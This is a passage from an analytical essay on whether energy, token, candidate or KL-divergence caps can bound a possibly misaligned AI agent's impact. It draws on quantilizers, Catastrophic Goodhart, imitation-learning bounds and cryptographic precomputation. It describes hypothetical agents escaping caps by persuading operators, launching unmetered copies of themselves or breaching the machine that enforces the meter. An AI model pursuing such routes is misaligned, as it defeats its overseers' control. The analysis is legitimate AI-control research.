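Gwern also argues that small advantages can add up to large ones, as they would for an investor who beats the market by 1% every year. He compares Magnus Carlsen, whose chess rating peaked at 2882, with Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. Treating that as its chance of winning each game, Gwern calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

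The gain from compounding depends on how many rounds the agent gets. An edge of 1% per round increases a stake by about 10% after ten rounds and 35% after thirty, and it takes 463 rounds to multiply the stake by a hundred. A cap on rounds or actions therefore works well against an agent with a small advantage in each round, but much less well against one that can win everything in a single round.

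Gwern doesn't deny that returns diminish. Cats have about eleven times as many neurons as mice, but he remarks that they aren't as good at catching mice as one would expect. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and they have taken over the planet anyway. Diminishing returns can therefore coexist with enormous effects. The comparison is weaker evidence about capped agents, because humans had thousands of generations to accumulate knowledge and no cap on the resources they used.

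Gwern thinks we can infer little from complexity theory about what any particular agent can do, and that someone who wants to limit an AI through its computing resources needs a much more detailed analysis of what those resources let it do. His conclusion removes a general argument that powerful actions must take a lot of computation to find, but leaves open whether they do.

Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation, and Gwern objects that a powerful agent can get more. Gwern grants that the assumption might suit an AI permanently confined to one computer, but asks "how intelligent could such an AI possibly be if it can't get out?" A resource cap is meant to create this situation, so his objection depends on whether an agent can use a small budget to get a larger one.

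### Finds that enlarge the budget

In the million-action example, suppose the agent may now perform two actions instead of one, still with a thousand tests, and that a thousand of the million actions would loosen the cap so that it could then test as much as it liked. One such action might persuade the operator to raise the limit, and another might start a copy of the agent on an unmetered computer. The agent has about a 63% chance of finding one of these with its thousand tests. If it does, it can perform that action, test everything else, and then find and perform the exceptional action. Its chance of success therefore rises from 0.1% to about 63%.

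If only ten actions would loosen the cap, the chance is about 1%. So the protection depends mostly on how hard it is to find the easiest way around the cap, however rare the exceptional action is. If Turner is right about resource-seeking, nearly every capable agent has a reason to look for a way around the cap first. Yudkowsky's humans do this too, talking their way onto the internet, taking over servers and stealing money before they build anything.

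One forum commenter wrote that an operator who relies on a cap is hoping the AI's search for a way around it will fail. The commenter suggested instead giving the AI a goal that needs few resources. But then the operator has to get the goal right, and avoiding that was the main attraction of a cap.

Some of the growth depends on whether the cap counts reinvested profits. If an operator gives a trading program $1,000 and lets it reinvest its profits, a gain of 10% per round will leave it with over $100,000 after 49 rounds, without it breaking any rule. The operator could instead cap total spending at $1,000. That rule is easy to write, and it would stop the program from using its profits to buy further trades.

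Persuasion and break-ins are harder to rule out. The argument assumes that the agent, on its original budget, can find and carry out a way to affect whatever enforces the cap. An operator can make this less likely by running the meter on a machine the agent can't access and by refusing all requests for a larger budget. The agent's first step is also subject to the cap, so supporters' arguments about the difficulty of search apply to it. But this search is easier, because the agent needs to find only one weak point in the cap's enforcement, while the operator has to protect all of them.

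### How much thinking a kilowatt-hour buys

Some opponents of caps would say that an energy limit is useless even if it holds, because thinking needs so little energy. Physics does set a minimum. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. At that minimum, a kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) is enough for about 1.25 × 10^27 erasures, or roughly one for every possible 90-bit password. But each further bit doubles the number of passwords, so one erasure for every possible 128-bit password would need about 270 billion kilowatt-hours.

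Actual chips are far from this limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum efficiency of conventional chips, given the energy needed to switch transistors reliably and send signals along wires. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 simple operations on four-bit numbers per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. The estimate is very uncertain and excludes reversible chips, which could in principle avoid much of the heat loss.

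NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre full of its current Vera Rubin chips at 2 × 10^21 four-bit operations per second, or 7.2 × 10^19 per kilowatt-hour. This is a peak rating that assumes the chips can skip many multiplications by zero. Even at that rating, each operation uses about 17 million times the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit.

An operator needs to know how many tokens a given amount of energy will produce. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this for a 27-billion-parameter model on a server with two NVIDIA graphics processors. The server used 0.92 joules per token written when it handled many chat requests at once, and about 58 joules per token, or 63 times as much, when a single agent worked through 50 programming tasks one after another. The agent had the server to itself, it reread a growing record of its work at every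 step, and the graphics processors sat nearly idle while it ran tests and other tools. The average programming task used 0.83 kilowatt-hours.

| Basis | What one kilowatt-hour buys |
|---|---|
| Physical limit at room temperature | 1.25 × 10^27 bit erasures |
| Best conventional chips, central estimate by Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^22 four-bit operations |
| Vera Rubin data centre, peak rating by NVIDIA | 7.2 × 10^19 four-bit operations |
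| Busy server measured by Luo and colleagues | 3.9 million tokens |
| The same server with one programming agent | 62,000 tokens |

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates that a model with 120 billion parameters uses 0.37 joules per token written. This figure is calculated from the model's size, not measured on an agent at work, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the figure for the busy server.

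An energy cap can limit an agent's thinking today if it counts the energy used by the agent's computer. One kilowatt-hour is enough for a lone agent to do about one programming task, and the 10 megajoules in the early forum proposal would be enough for about three. On a fixed machine, an energy cap works much like a token cap. When Luo and colleagues let the model reason at length before answering mathematics problems, it wrote 21% to 75% more tokens, but the energy per token changed by less than 1%.

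A limit on power, the rate at which the machine uses energy, has less predictable effects. Lowering the limit on each graphics processor from 600 to 400 watts didn't slow the model's reasoning, because each processor had been drawing only about 420 watts. At 300 watts the model ran at a third of the speed and used 2.5 times as much energy per token. A meter that covers only the graphics processors misses 41% to 45% of the server's energy.

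The main weakness of an energy cap is that the same amount of energy can allow very different amounts of search. Suppose each test in the million-action example takes 1,000 tokens. With one kilowatt-hour, a lone agent on this server can run about 62 tests, which gives it a 0.006% chance of finding the exceptional action. At the busy server's rate, it can run about 3,900 tests and has a 0.4% chance. If hardware became 200 times as efficient as that, it could run about 780,000 tests and would have a 78% chance. An operator would therefore have to keep lowering a cap set in kilowatt-hours as hardware improved. Setting the cap in tokens would avoid this, though a more capable model might still need fewer tokens for each test.

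## How a search budget translates into expected impact

An energy or token cap determines roughly how many actions an agent can consider before it acts. To turn that number into a limit on impact, an operator needs a model of where the agent's ideas come from. A theorem about one simple model shows that if an agent considers n candidate actions, its expected impact is at most n times what it would have been without any search. The theorem holds for any goal, but it depends on assumptions that real agents may not meet.

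### At most n times likelier

The model starts from the agent's base distribution, the probabilities with which the agent would pick each action without searching. The agent draws n candidates at random from this distribution, tests them and performs one. It can use any rule to choose, including always performing the most destructive candidate.

If an action has base probability p, each of the agent's n draws produces it with probability p. The agent can perform the action only if at least one draw produces it, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. So the agent performs the action with probability at most np.

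Expected impact weights each action's impact, which is never negative, by its probability. Searching multiplies no probability by more than n, so it multiplies the total by at most n:

expected impact with n candidates ≤ n × expected impact of the base distribution.

In the million-action example, an agent with no idea where to look is equally likely to pick any action. Without searching, its expected impact is about 2, with 1 from the exceptional action and 1 from the ordinary actions. With a thousand candidates, the limit on expected impact is about 2,000, but the true value is about 1,000, as given earlier, because search can't increase the ordinary actions' contribution.

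The theorem applies only when tests have no effects of their own and the agent draws its candidates from the base distribution, using tests only to choose among them. An agent that uses the result of one test to decide what to consider next can do far better, as in the earlier case where 20 questions that each halve the list find one action in a million.

A weaker limit covers that kind of agent. Suppose it gets k yes-or-no answers before it acts, and compare it with an agent that follows the same procedure but gets its answers from coin flips. The coin flips match the true answers with probability 1/2^k, so the real agent performs any given action at most 2^k times as often as the coin-flipping agent. For 20 answers the factor is about a million, which an agent can reach by using each answer to halve the list. For a thousand answers the factor has 302 digits and the limit is useless. An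 operator who relies on the factor n is therefore assuming that the agent tries options at random and doesn't use answers to narrow the list.

A cap on output works similarly. An agent that can send only 20 bits has about a million possible messages, so it can't send any message more than a million times as often as a random generator would.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed building this kind of limit into agents. Her quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top few percent of a base distribution, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times.

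A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of actions makes each of them 100 times likelier and rules out the rest. An agent that draws 100 candidates and performs the best one behaves similarly, because its choice falls in the top 1% about 63% of the time. Both can raise expected cost by at most a factor of 100, but the quantilizer does better on its goal on average. MIRI describes quantilization as optimal among strategies that limit costs in this way. If no action may become more than 100 times likelier, the best an agent can do is make the highest-ranked actions 100 times likelier until it runs out of probability, which is what the quantilizer does.

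MIRI warns against an agent that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If one in a million of the plans that human traders would try causes a crash, a quantilizer that picks from their top 1% will choose such a plan at most one time in 10,000. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction for general readers, describes the chance of extreme behaviour as tiny, which is true only if such behaviour is rare enough in the base distribution.

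A quantilizer's limit comes from its decision rule, which its designers have to build in. A cap on candidates gives the same factor whatever the agent's decision rule, so it is more useful for an agent whose goals the operator distrusts. But operators can measure how much an agent computes more easily than they can control where it gets its candidates.

Taylor's proposal also has to deal with agents that hand their work to a more dangerous agent. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such a handoff is bizarre under its base distribution. The theorem can be used to check caps for a similar problem. In the earlier example, a thousand of the million actions loosened the cap, after which the agent could test everything and cause an impact of 1,000,000. The base distribution has to include these consequences. An agent that picks its first action without searching would loosen the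 cap once in a thousand times, so its expected impact is about 1,000 instead of 2. With a thousand candidates, the limit rises to about 1,000,000, the same as the impact of testing everything, so it gives no protection.

### Knowledge and search in the same units

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015), a paper on how agents decide with limited time, memory or computation, treats a decision as a search in which the agent draws options at random until it hits a target. If the target has probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average. The paper defines the decision's difficulty as proportional to the logarithm of that number, which can be measured in bits. On this scale, the 20 bits needed to pick out one action in a million correspond to a million draws, and a thousand draws correspond to about 10 bits. Each further bit doubles both the number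 of draws and the limit on expected impact.

Difficulties measured in bits add up. If an agent already knows that the exceptional action is among a particular thousand, that knowledge supplies 10 of the 20 bits needed to find it, and the other 10 require only a thousand draws. Ten bits of prior knowledge therefore help as much as a search budget a thousand times larger. Ortega and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, an agent that already knows the best option will look only at that one.

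The factor-n theorem still holds for an agent with prior knowledge, but the base distribution changes. Even without searching, an agent that has narrowed the million actions to the right thousand would pick the exceptional one once in a thousand times. Its base expected impact is then about 1,000, and the cap of a thousand candidates that held the uninformed agent to 2,000 doesn't limit it at all. The operator has to use the base distribution of the agent that is running. Figures measured on an earlier, less capable model will be too low if the new model's first guesses are better.

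### How the shape of the distribution matters

The factor n is a worst case, and the real increase is often much smaller. In one simulation, Ortega and colleagues gave an agent a million options whose values were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The agent's results improved less and less as it searched more. Picking the best of 100 such options would yield 0.98 on average, only about three times the 0.33 expected without searching. The gain is small because good options are common and none is worth more than 1.

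The impacts of real actions may have no such ceiling. If the agent wants as much impact as possible and its tests measure impact perfectly, its expected impact is the expected value of the largest of n draws. That value depends on how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger.

If impact follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance that an action's impact exceeds x is e^(−x), so the chance of exceeding a given impact falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra unit. The expected largest impact among n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or roughly the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. For 10,000 draws, it is about 9.8.

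A Pareto distribution with index 2 and minimum 1 has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large values account for much of the total. The chance of exceeding x is 1/x², so exceeding an impact ten times as large is only a hundred times less likely. The expected largest of n draws is close to the square root of πn, or about 177 for 10,000 draws.

| Candidates considered | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, index 2, minimum 1 | One exceptional action in a million |
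|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 17.7 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 177 | 9,951 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1,772 | 632,000 |

If impacts are exponentially distributed, cutting the candidates from a million to a hundred reduces the expected impact only from 14.4 to 5.2. In the case of the single exceptional action, the same cut reduces it from 632,000 to 101. A cap on candidates therefore reduces expected impact most where the largest impacts are most extreme, provided that the agent has no better way to find them than drawing at random.

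Heavy-tailed cases are probably more realistic for the actions that worry people. Financial returns have heavy tails, and a small share of software flaws seems to account for most of the damage. If the tail is heavy enough, as in a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so a bound of n times the mean sets no limit. Real impacts are finite, but their mean can still depend almost entirely on the largest possible event.

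This makes it hard for an operator to estimate the base expected impact by watching the agent. If the exceptional action has an impact of a billion, the true mean is about 1,001. An operator who observes 10,000 unsearched actions has a 99% chance of seeing only ordinary ones and concluding that the mean is 1. The operator would then calculate that searching a thousand candidates can't produce an expected impact above 1,000, when the true value is about a million.

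### Limits on KL divergence

Some researchers measure an agent's budget by how far its behaviour has moved from the base distribution, regardless of what caused the change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's new probability to its base probability, averaged over the actions the agent now takes. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, model limited deliberation as a cap on this divergence. The agent follows the base distribution when the cap is zero and is perfectly rational when there is no cap.

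A cap on candidates also caps KL divergence. If no action becomes more than n times as likely, none of the logarithms that KL divergence averages exceeds log n, so the average can't either. A thousand candidates therefore allow at most about 10 bits. But a cap on KL divergence can still let one action become far more than n times as likely, because the cap applies only to the average. In the million-action example, an agent could perform the exceptional action 55% of the time and still have a KL divergence of about 10 bits from the base distribution, while an agent that drew a thousand candidates would perform it 0.1% of the time.

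Heavy tails make the gap much worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train one model on human judgements to score outputs, then train a language model to score well while penalising its KL divergence from its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the scores have a heavy tail under the original behaviour, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

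The construction leaves the agent's behaviour almost unchanged. It picks a very high threshold t and raises the total probability of exceeding it to c/t, where c is a constant. The average rises by about c or more, since the agent gets at least t with probability c/t. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much likelier these extreme outcomes became. As t grows, c/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence goes to zero.

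With the Pareto distribution above, a policy can raise expected impact a lot while diverging little from the base distribution. Let t be a million and c be 100. The base distribution exceeds a million once in 10^12 draws. The new policy exceeds it once in 10,000, with an average impact of two million when it does. The policy's expected impact is therefore about 202, compared with 2 for the base distribution, and its KL divergence is 0.0025 bits. Choosing the best of 10,000 draws from the base distribution gives an expected impact of only 177. If t is a billion and c is 100,000, the policy's expected impact is about 200,000, and the divergence is still only 0.0045 bits.

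A cap on candidates rules out both policies, because each makes the extreme outcomes at least a hundred million times likelier. With 10,000 candidates, the factor-n limit on the average is 20,000, even for very heavy tails, as long as the mean is finite. Limiting KL divergence works much better when tails are light. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average then stays bounded and returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, a divergence of 0.0025 bits can raise the average to at most about 1.06.

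To find out which case applies, the researchers examined the scores that two open models give to text. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 outputs of a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores for random token strings were ambiguous. The researchers also used optimisation to find strings with unusually high scores. The chat model was so unlikely to produce the best of these that making it do so 1% of the time would have used about 19 bits of divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.026.

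This is reassuring about those two models, but it is weak evidence about impact. A sample of 16,000 outputs will usually miss a one-in-a-million event, and a scoring model rates text rather than measuring an action's effect in the world. Kwa and colleagues expect that future sources of reward could have heavy tails, and give the example of a trading agent rewarded according to its profits.

Heavy tails also reduce the benefit of searching. Suppose an action's score is its true usefulness plus an independent error, and large errors are much more common than great usefulness. Kwa and colleagues prove that actions with very high scores are then no more useful on average than actions drawn from the base distribution. If the errors are side effects that the score wrongly rewards, a larger search budget leads to bigger side effects and hardly any more usefulness.

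### When the base is a learned imitation

An operator would like a base distribution that gives terrible actions zero probability, because n times zero is still zero. A careful person's behaviour seems like a good choice, but the operator doesn't have that person's probabilities, only a model trained to predict what the person would do. Language models also begin as predictors of text that people wrote.

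Suppose a careful employee would never delete the company's backups, but a model of the employee gives this a probability of one in a million. An agent that draws a thousand candidates from the model might delete the backups once in a thousand times. The theorem still holds relative to the model, but it gives no protection relative to the employee. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) similarly shows that an agent and a trusted person can both be arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence while the agent is infinitely far from the person. Training doesn't remove the problem, because it teaches the model to give high probability to what the person did but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to things the person never does.

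That paper's main theorem concerns how large these stray probabilities must be. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of data. Each hypothesis about the person is a computer program, and each extra bit of length halves its weight.

1. Take any hypothesis that has predicted the person well. Add a clause to it saying that after some event E, the person will pursue a certain reward as effectively as possible. E can be any event that has never happened, such as the first time an action would send an email to the White House.
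2. The original and altered hypotheses have made identical predictions so far, so no past data can favour one over the other.
3. If the clause adds D bits to the program, the imitator must give the altered hypothesis at least 1/2^D as much weight as the original.
4. Once E happens, an agent can therefore pursue the reward almost perfectly at a total KL divergence of only about D bits from the imitator.

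D is small when the reward and the event are both simple to describe. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the problem much, because it only rules out events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

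The theorem is a bigger problem for KL budgets than for caps on candidates. Suppose D is 100 bits. Finding the reward-seeking policy by sampling from the imitator would take about 10^30 draws, which no search budget allows. But an agent whose behaviour diverges by 0.01 bits per token uses up 100 bits in 10,000 tokens. Training that gradually adjusts the agent's behaviour could in principle reach a policy that random sampling would not find in practice. Whether a search budget protects the operator therefore depends on whether the agent has already gone through such training.

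No real model can carry out Solomonoff induction, so the theorem may not describe real models. Cohen and colleagues tested a weaker prediction by training Mixtral-8x7B, a language model, with a KL penalty that kept it near its original version. The original tended not to rule out simple behaviours, which the trained agent exploited. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

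Replacing KL divergence with another measure, such as total variation distance, can make things worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability an agent has moved from one set of actions to another, so a budget of 0.1 would let the agent carry out the worst possible plan 10% of the time, even if the base were a perfect copy of the trusted person.

Cohen and colleagues suggest using an imitator that asks the person for help whenever it is uncertain. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a limit on this imitator's divergence in the direction an operator needs, from imitator to person. The total divergence grows at most in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power 2/3, so with a thousand times as many steps, the limit on the total is a hundred times larger and the limit on the average per step is ten times smaller. This imitator also can't run exactly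 on any real computer, and Cohen and colleagues say they lack the tools to test an approximate version.

### Accidents

The base term in the theorem includes accidental leverage, meaning very large effects that the agent causes without looking for them. In the million-action example, an agent that doesn't search still picks the exceptional action one time in a million. A cap on search can't reduce this, because n can't be less than one. Only restricting what the agent can do, or giving it a better base distribution, lowers the base term.

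If an agent draws five candidates at random and picks one using a goal unrelated to impact, its expected impact equals that of the base distribution, so halving its search budget doesn't change its expected impact. Searching makes the agent more dangerous only if its goal favours actions with large effects.

Searching can even make an agent safer. A well-meaning agent might have a disastrous idea one time in a thousand. If it can check its first idea without error and draw a second when the first fails, the chance of disaster falls to one in a million. Capping the agent at one idea removes this protection. A cap therefore helps against an agent that wants large effects but harms one that is trying to avoid them, and the operator often doesn't know which kind is running.

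### Many episodes

A cap that makes finding the exceptional action unlikely in one episode can still leave it likely over a thousand. An agent with a 0.1% chance of finding it in each episode has about a 10% chance of finding it at least once in 100 episodes, and a 63% chance in 1,000. To keep the chance over 1,000 episodes below 1%, the operator would have to cut the chance per episode to about 0.001%. In the million-action example, that means allowing ten tests per episode instead of a thousand.

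The 63% figure applies if the agent starts afresh in every episode. An agent that keeps a list of the actions it has ruled out will have tested all million actions after 1,000 episodes, so it is certain to find the exceptional one.

The chances don't always accumulate over episodes. An operator's 0.1% estimate might reflect doubt about whether the model has a dangerous ability at all, rather than a success rate of one in a thousand attempts. In that case, a model with the ability would use it in the first episode and a model without it never would, so the chance after 1,000 episodes would still be 0.1%.

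Harm can also come from a sequence of fairly ordinary actions. MIRI says that Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% of human actions in each of ten rounds, each choice is at most 10 times as likely as it would be for a person, but the whole sequence can be 10^10 times as likely. If the harms from each round add up, the expected total is still at most 10 times the human one. But if the harm depends on the combination of actions, as when ten small transfers empty an account, the limit for the whole sequence is too loose to be useful.

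*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. It handles the first kind of harm because it treats the unknown cost as a penalty within the reward. For harm that depends on the combination, the quantilizer could instead choose a plan for all ten rounds at once from the top 10% of human plans. The factor of 10 then covers the whole sequence, but it comes to only about 1.26 per round if spread evenly, so the agent can improve on a person much less in any one round.

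The same reasoning applies to caps on candidates. An agent that considers a thousand candidates in each of two rounds can make a particular pair of actions a million times more likely. To limit that increase to a factor of a thousand, the operator has to cap the agent at about 32 candidates per round.

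## Search done before the cap applies, or by others

The limits on tests and candidates cover only what an agent uses after the cap takes effect. But an agent can start with the results of work that didn't count against its cap, such as a table computed last year, the training of its own model, a paper on the internet or a message from another agent. Much of the disagreement about caps comes from whether this work is counted. Supporters who say that a powerful action takes enormous resources to find and opponents who say it takes almost none can both be right about the same action, because the supporters may be counting everyone who helped find it and the opponents only the agent that performs it.

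Precomputation is work done before the cap applies whose results reduce the work needed for later searches. Cryptography has the clearest examples because researchers can count both the work done in advance and the work that remains.

### Breaking codes in advance

Suppose a cipher has N possible keys. An attacker who has a message and its encrypted form can try every key until one turns the first into the second, which takes up to N operations and almost no memory. Alternatively, the attacker can encrypt one common message under all N keys in advance and store the results. If someone later encrypts that message, the attacker can find the key by looking up the encrypted form.

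Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, found a method between these extremes. It uses a function that encrypts the common message under a key and shortens the result to the length of a key. The output can serve as the next key, so applying the function repeatedly forms a chain.

1. In advance, the attacker picks a random key and applies the function over and over to make a chain of keys. The attacker makes many chains and stores only the first and last key of each.
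2. Later, someone encrypts the common message under an unknown key. The attacker shortens the result and keeps applying the function until it gives a key that ends a stored chain.
3. The attacker recomputes that chain from its first key. The unknown key is usually the link just before the shortened message.

Making the chains in advance takes about N operations, as many as trying every key once. After that, finding each new key takes about N^(2/3) operations and N^(2/3) stored entries. Hellman leaves the advance work out of the N^(2/3) totals because the attacker can do it "at the cryptanalyst's leisure", though he checks that it wouldn't take unreasonably long.

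An attacker can use more memory to save operations. If a cipher has N possible keys, an attacker with M stored entries needs about (N/M)² operations to find the right one. With a million keys and a cap of a thousand operations, an attacker with no stored entries has a 0.1% chance of finding the key, as in the million-action example. With about 32,000 entries, the chance is better than even. If the operator also limits memory to a thousand entries, the chance falls to about 8%, still about 80 times the chance with no stored entries.

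A cap on computation therefore works much better with a cap on memory. *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* says that people usually measure algorithms by counting the operations that all the processors perform, and it sets out to combine steps and memory into one measure. Memory used to be harder to overlook. Hellman planned a machine to attack the Data Encryption Standard, a US government cipher with 56-bit keys, and its stored data would have filled 10,000 magnetic tapes. The same 10^13 bits now fit on one drive. He estimated that the machine would take about a year to prepare and would then find 100 keys a day for roughly $10 each, compared with $5,000 each for trying every key.

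Precomputation has also broken real internet connections. Many connections begin with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret key over a public line. Each picks a secret number, combines it with a large prime number that both know, and sends the result. An eavesdropper who can work back from either result to the secret number can compute the key. The first three of the four stages in the fastest known method depend only on the prime, so an attacker can do them once and then repeat only the last stage for each connection that uses that prime.

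Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe Logjam, an attack first published in 2015 that exploits this. They ran the first three stages for two 512-bit primes, a length still in use because 1990s US export rules had required weak encryption. Each prime took seven days and about 89,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). Recovering a key then took a median of 70 seconds on a 36-core server, less than 1/100,000 of that computation. The two primes were enough for 92% of the popular websites that still accepted 512-bit primes, because most sites had copied the same defaults.

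The paper also estimates the work for longer primes:

| Length of prime | Work done once per prime | Work for each later key | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 3.6 core-years | 10 core-minutes | about 190,000 |
| 768 bits | 4,920 core-years | 43 core-hours | about 1 million |
| 1,024 bits | about 6 million core-years | 30 core-days | about 70 million |

The 512-bit figure is lower than in the original run because the software had improved. Adrian and colleagues call the 1,024-bit figures crude, and estimates of this kind are often wrong by a factor of 10.

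In this case, the attacker can do a larger share of the work in advance as the prime gets longer and the problem gets harder. Breaking a key that uses a 1,024-bit prime would use up any reasonable budget for an attacker who starts from nothing, but an attacker who has stored the results of the advance work needs about 20 hours per key on a 36-core server.

An operator could try to count the advance work by adding an equal share of it to the work of recovering each key. In the 2015 run, that share would fall to the level of the 70-second step only after about 127,000 keys. But nobody knows how many keys the attacker will eventually recover when the first one is recovered, so the operator couldn't calculate the share in time to apply the cap.

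Defenders can make stored results useless by changing what the targets share. The other 8% of vulnerable websites used 463 different primes, and at a week each, an attacker would have needed almost nine years to prepare for all of them. An agent's precomputation likewise helps only with targets that resemble the ones it prepared for.

### Training as precomputation

Training a model is also work done in advance, though its results are harder to identify than a table. Sunehag's *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers terms that cover both. Before comparing resource use, he sets a system boundary, which determines whether the system includes only a model's trained weights or also its files and the program that runs it. He also specifies which operations count as work and how long the input may be, since a long enough input could contain the answer. His main terms are as follows.

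- Least work is the smallest amount of work with which the system, starting from its present state, can reach a given result.
- Depth is the least work when the input can be only slightly longer than the shortest program that produces an acceptable answer on a fixed reference computer.
- Grasp is the set of performance levels the system can reach at each work budget.
- Work-reducing information is anything the system retains that lowers the least work for a result.
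- Acquisition depth is the depth of another task, that of producing a system with the required ability.

In chess, for example, a short set of rules determines who wins with best play from every position with only a few pieces left. Working out all those results takes extensive computation, so the table of results is deep. Once someone has built the table, a program that includes it can look up any result with little computation.

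Sunehag distinguishes two amounts of work that the debate about caps tends to merge. Acquisition depth measures the work it takes to build a system that can find high-leverage actions, and least work measures the work that system then needs. A run-time cap applies only to the second. Sunehag treats resources that exist at the start as initial conditions, and writes that "counting their production requires extending the history to include it."

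The retained information can be very small, so a cap on memory doesn't always help. In Sunehag's example, each cell in a row holds 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, and 1 + 1 gives 0. Finding a cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 cell updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, as here, the answer is the sum of the cell's starting value and that of the cell that many places to its right. A program using this shortcut is only a few lines long, so a memory limit that excluded most of Hellman's entries would still allow it.

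Sunehag also proves a result that favours caps. For any fixed system whose limited runs a program can list, and any chosen amount of work, one can construct tasks with short descriptions that the system can't complete within that amount. Training therefore can't make a system quick at everything. However, he builds these tasks specifically to defeat the system, and the proof doesn't show whether any useful or harmful action is among them.

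Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace computation during play in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself while searching a tree of possible moves, and varied how many positions the trained networks could examine per move, from 1 to 512. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation let a network play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play, until it was examining only one position per move.

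Jones was surprised at first that training and run-time computation could so easily substitute for each other, because he thought run-time computation took much less. His explanation is that a program searching during a game has to improve its play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that might arise. Training therefore takes far more computation in total, but the developer trains the program only once.

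Jones also found that a Hex player with twice as much training computation as its opponent wins about two-thirds of the time. The win rate is the same in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins. If Hex works this way, training is like drawing candidates in advance, and a cap on candidates during play doesn't cover the ones already drawn. Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

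*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found a similar relation between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. This finding supports Jones's results on training but doesn't test his exchange rate between training and run-time computation.

The chess results go further, because the trained player doesn't look ahead at all. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks trained to predict the value that Stockfish, a strong chess engine that searches possible continuations, would give each legal move. The training data contained 15 billion of these values from 10 million games. Stockfish would need about 8,864 days (24 years) to compute them without parallel processing, or about a twentieth of a second per move. The largest networks played at grandmaster level against people online and played well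 in positions they hadn't seen, so they weren't just looking up stored answers.

*Stop Regressing* (2024) changed a network's training objective and closed its gap on 10,000 chess puzzles with a version of AlphaZero that runs 400 simulations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies another network that plays at that level without search, having learned from games in which search guided its choices. That network won the paper's own match 5–0, but its opponent was rated above 2100, well short of a grandmaster, so the result adds little evidence of grandmaster strength.

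An operator who had capped these programs at one position per move would have expected weak play. But board games suit this kind of training unusually well, because the rules never change and a program can generate as many practice positions as it needs. An agent that has to break into a particular company's network can't practise on that network beforehand, although it can practise on others with the same software.

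Sunehag describes developers who let a language model write many attempts at a problem, keep the better ones and train the model on them, so the results of search in one period are stored in the weights used in the next. He notes that the resulting model may have learned a method that helps with many tasks or may only have memorised answers. The evidence for language models is less exact, as he gives no exchange rate comparable to the one Jones measured.

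A better model needs less run-time work to succeed at a task. Suppose one model solves a task in 10% of its independent attempts, and another in 40%. To reach a 90% chance of at least one success, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs 5. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, then under a cap of 100,000 tokens the first model has a 65% chance of succeeding and the second has more than a 99% chance.

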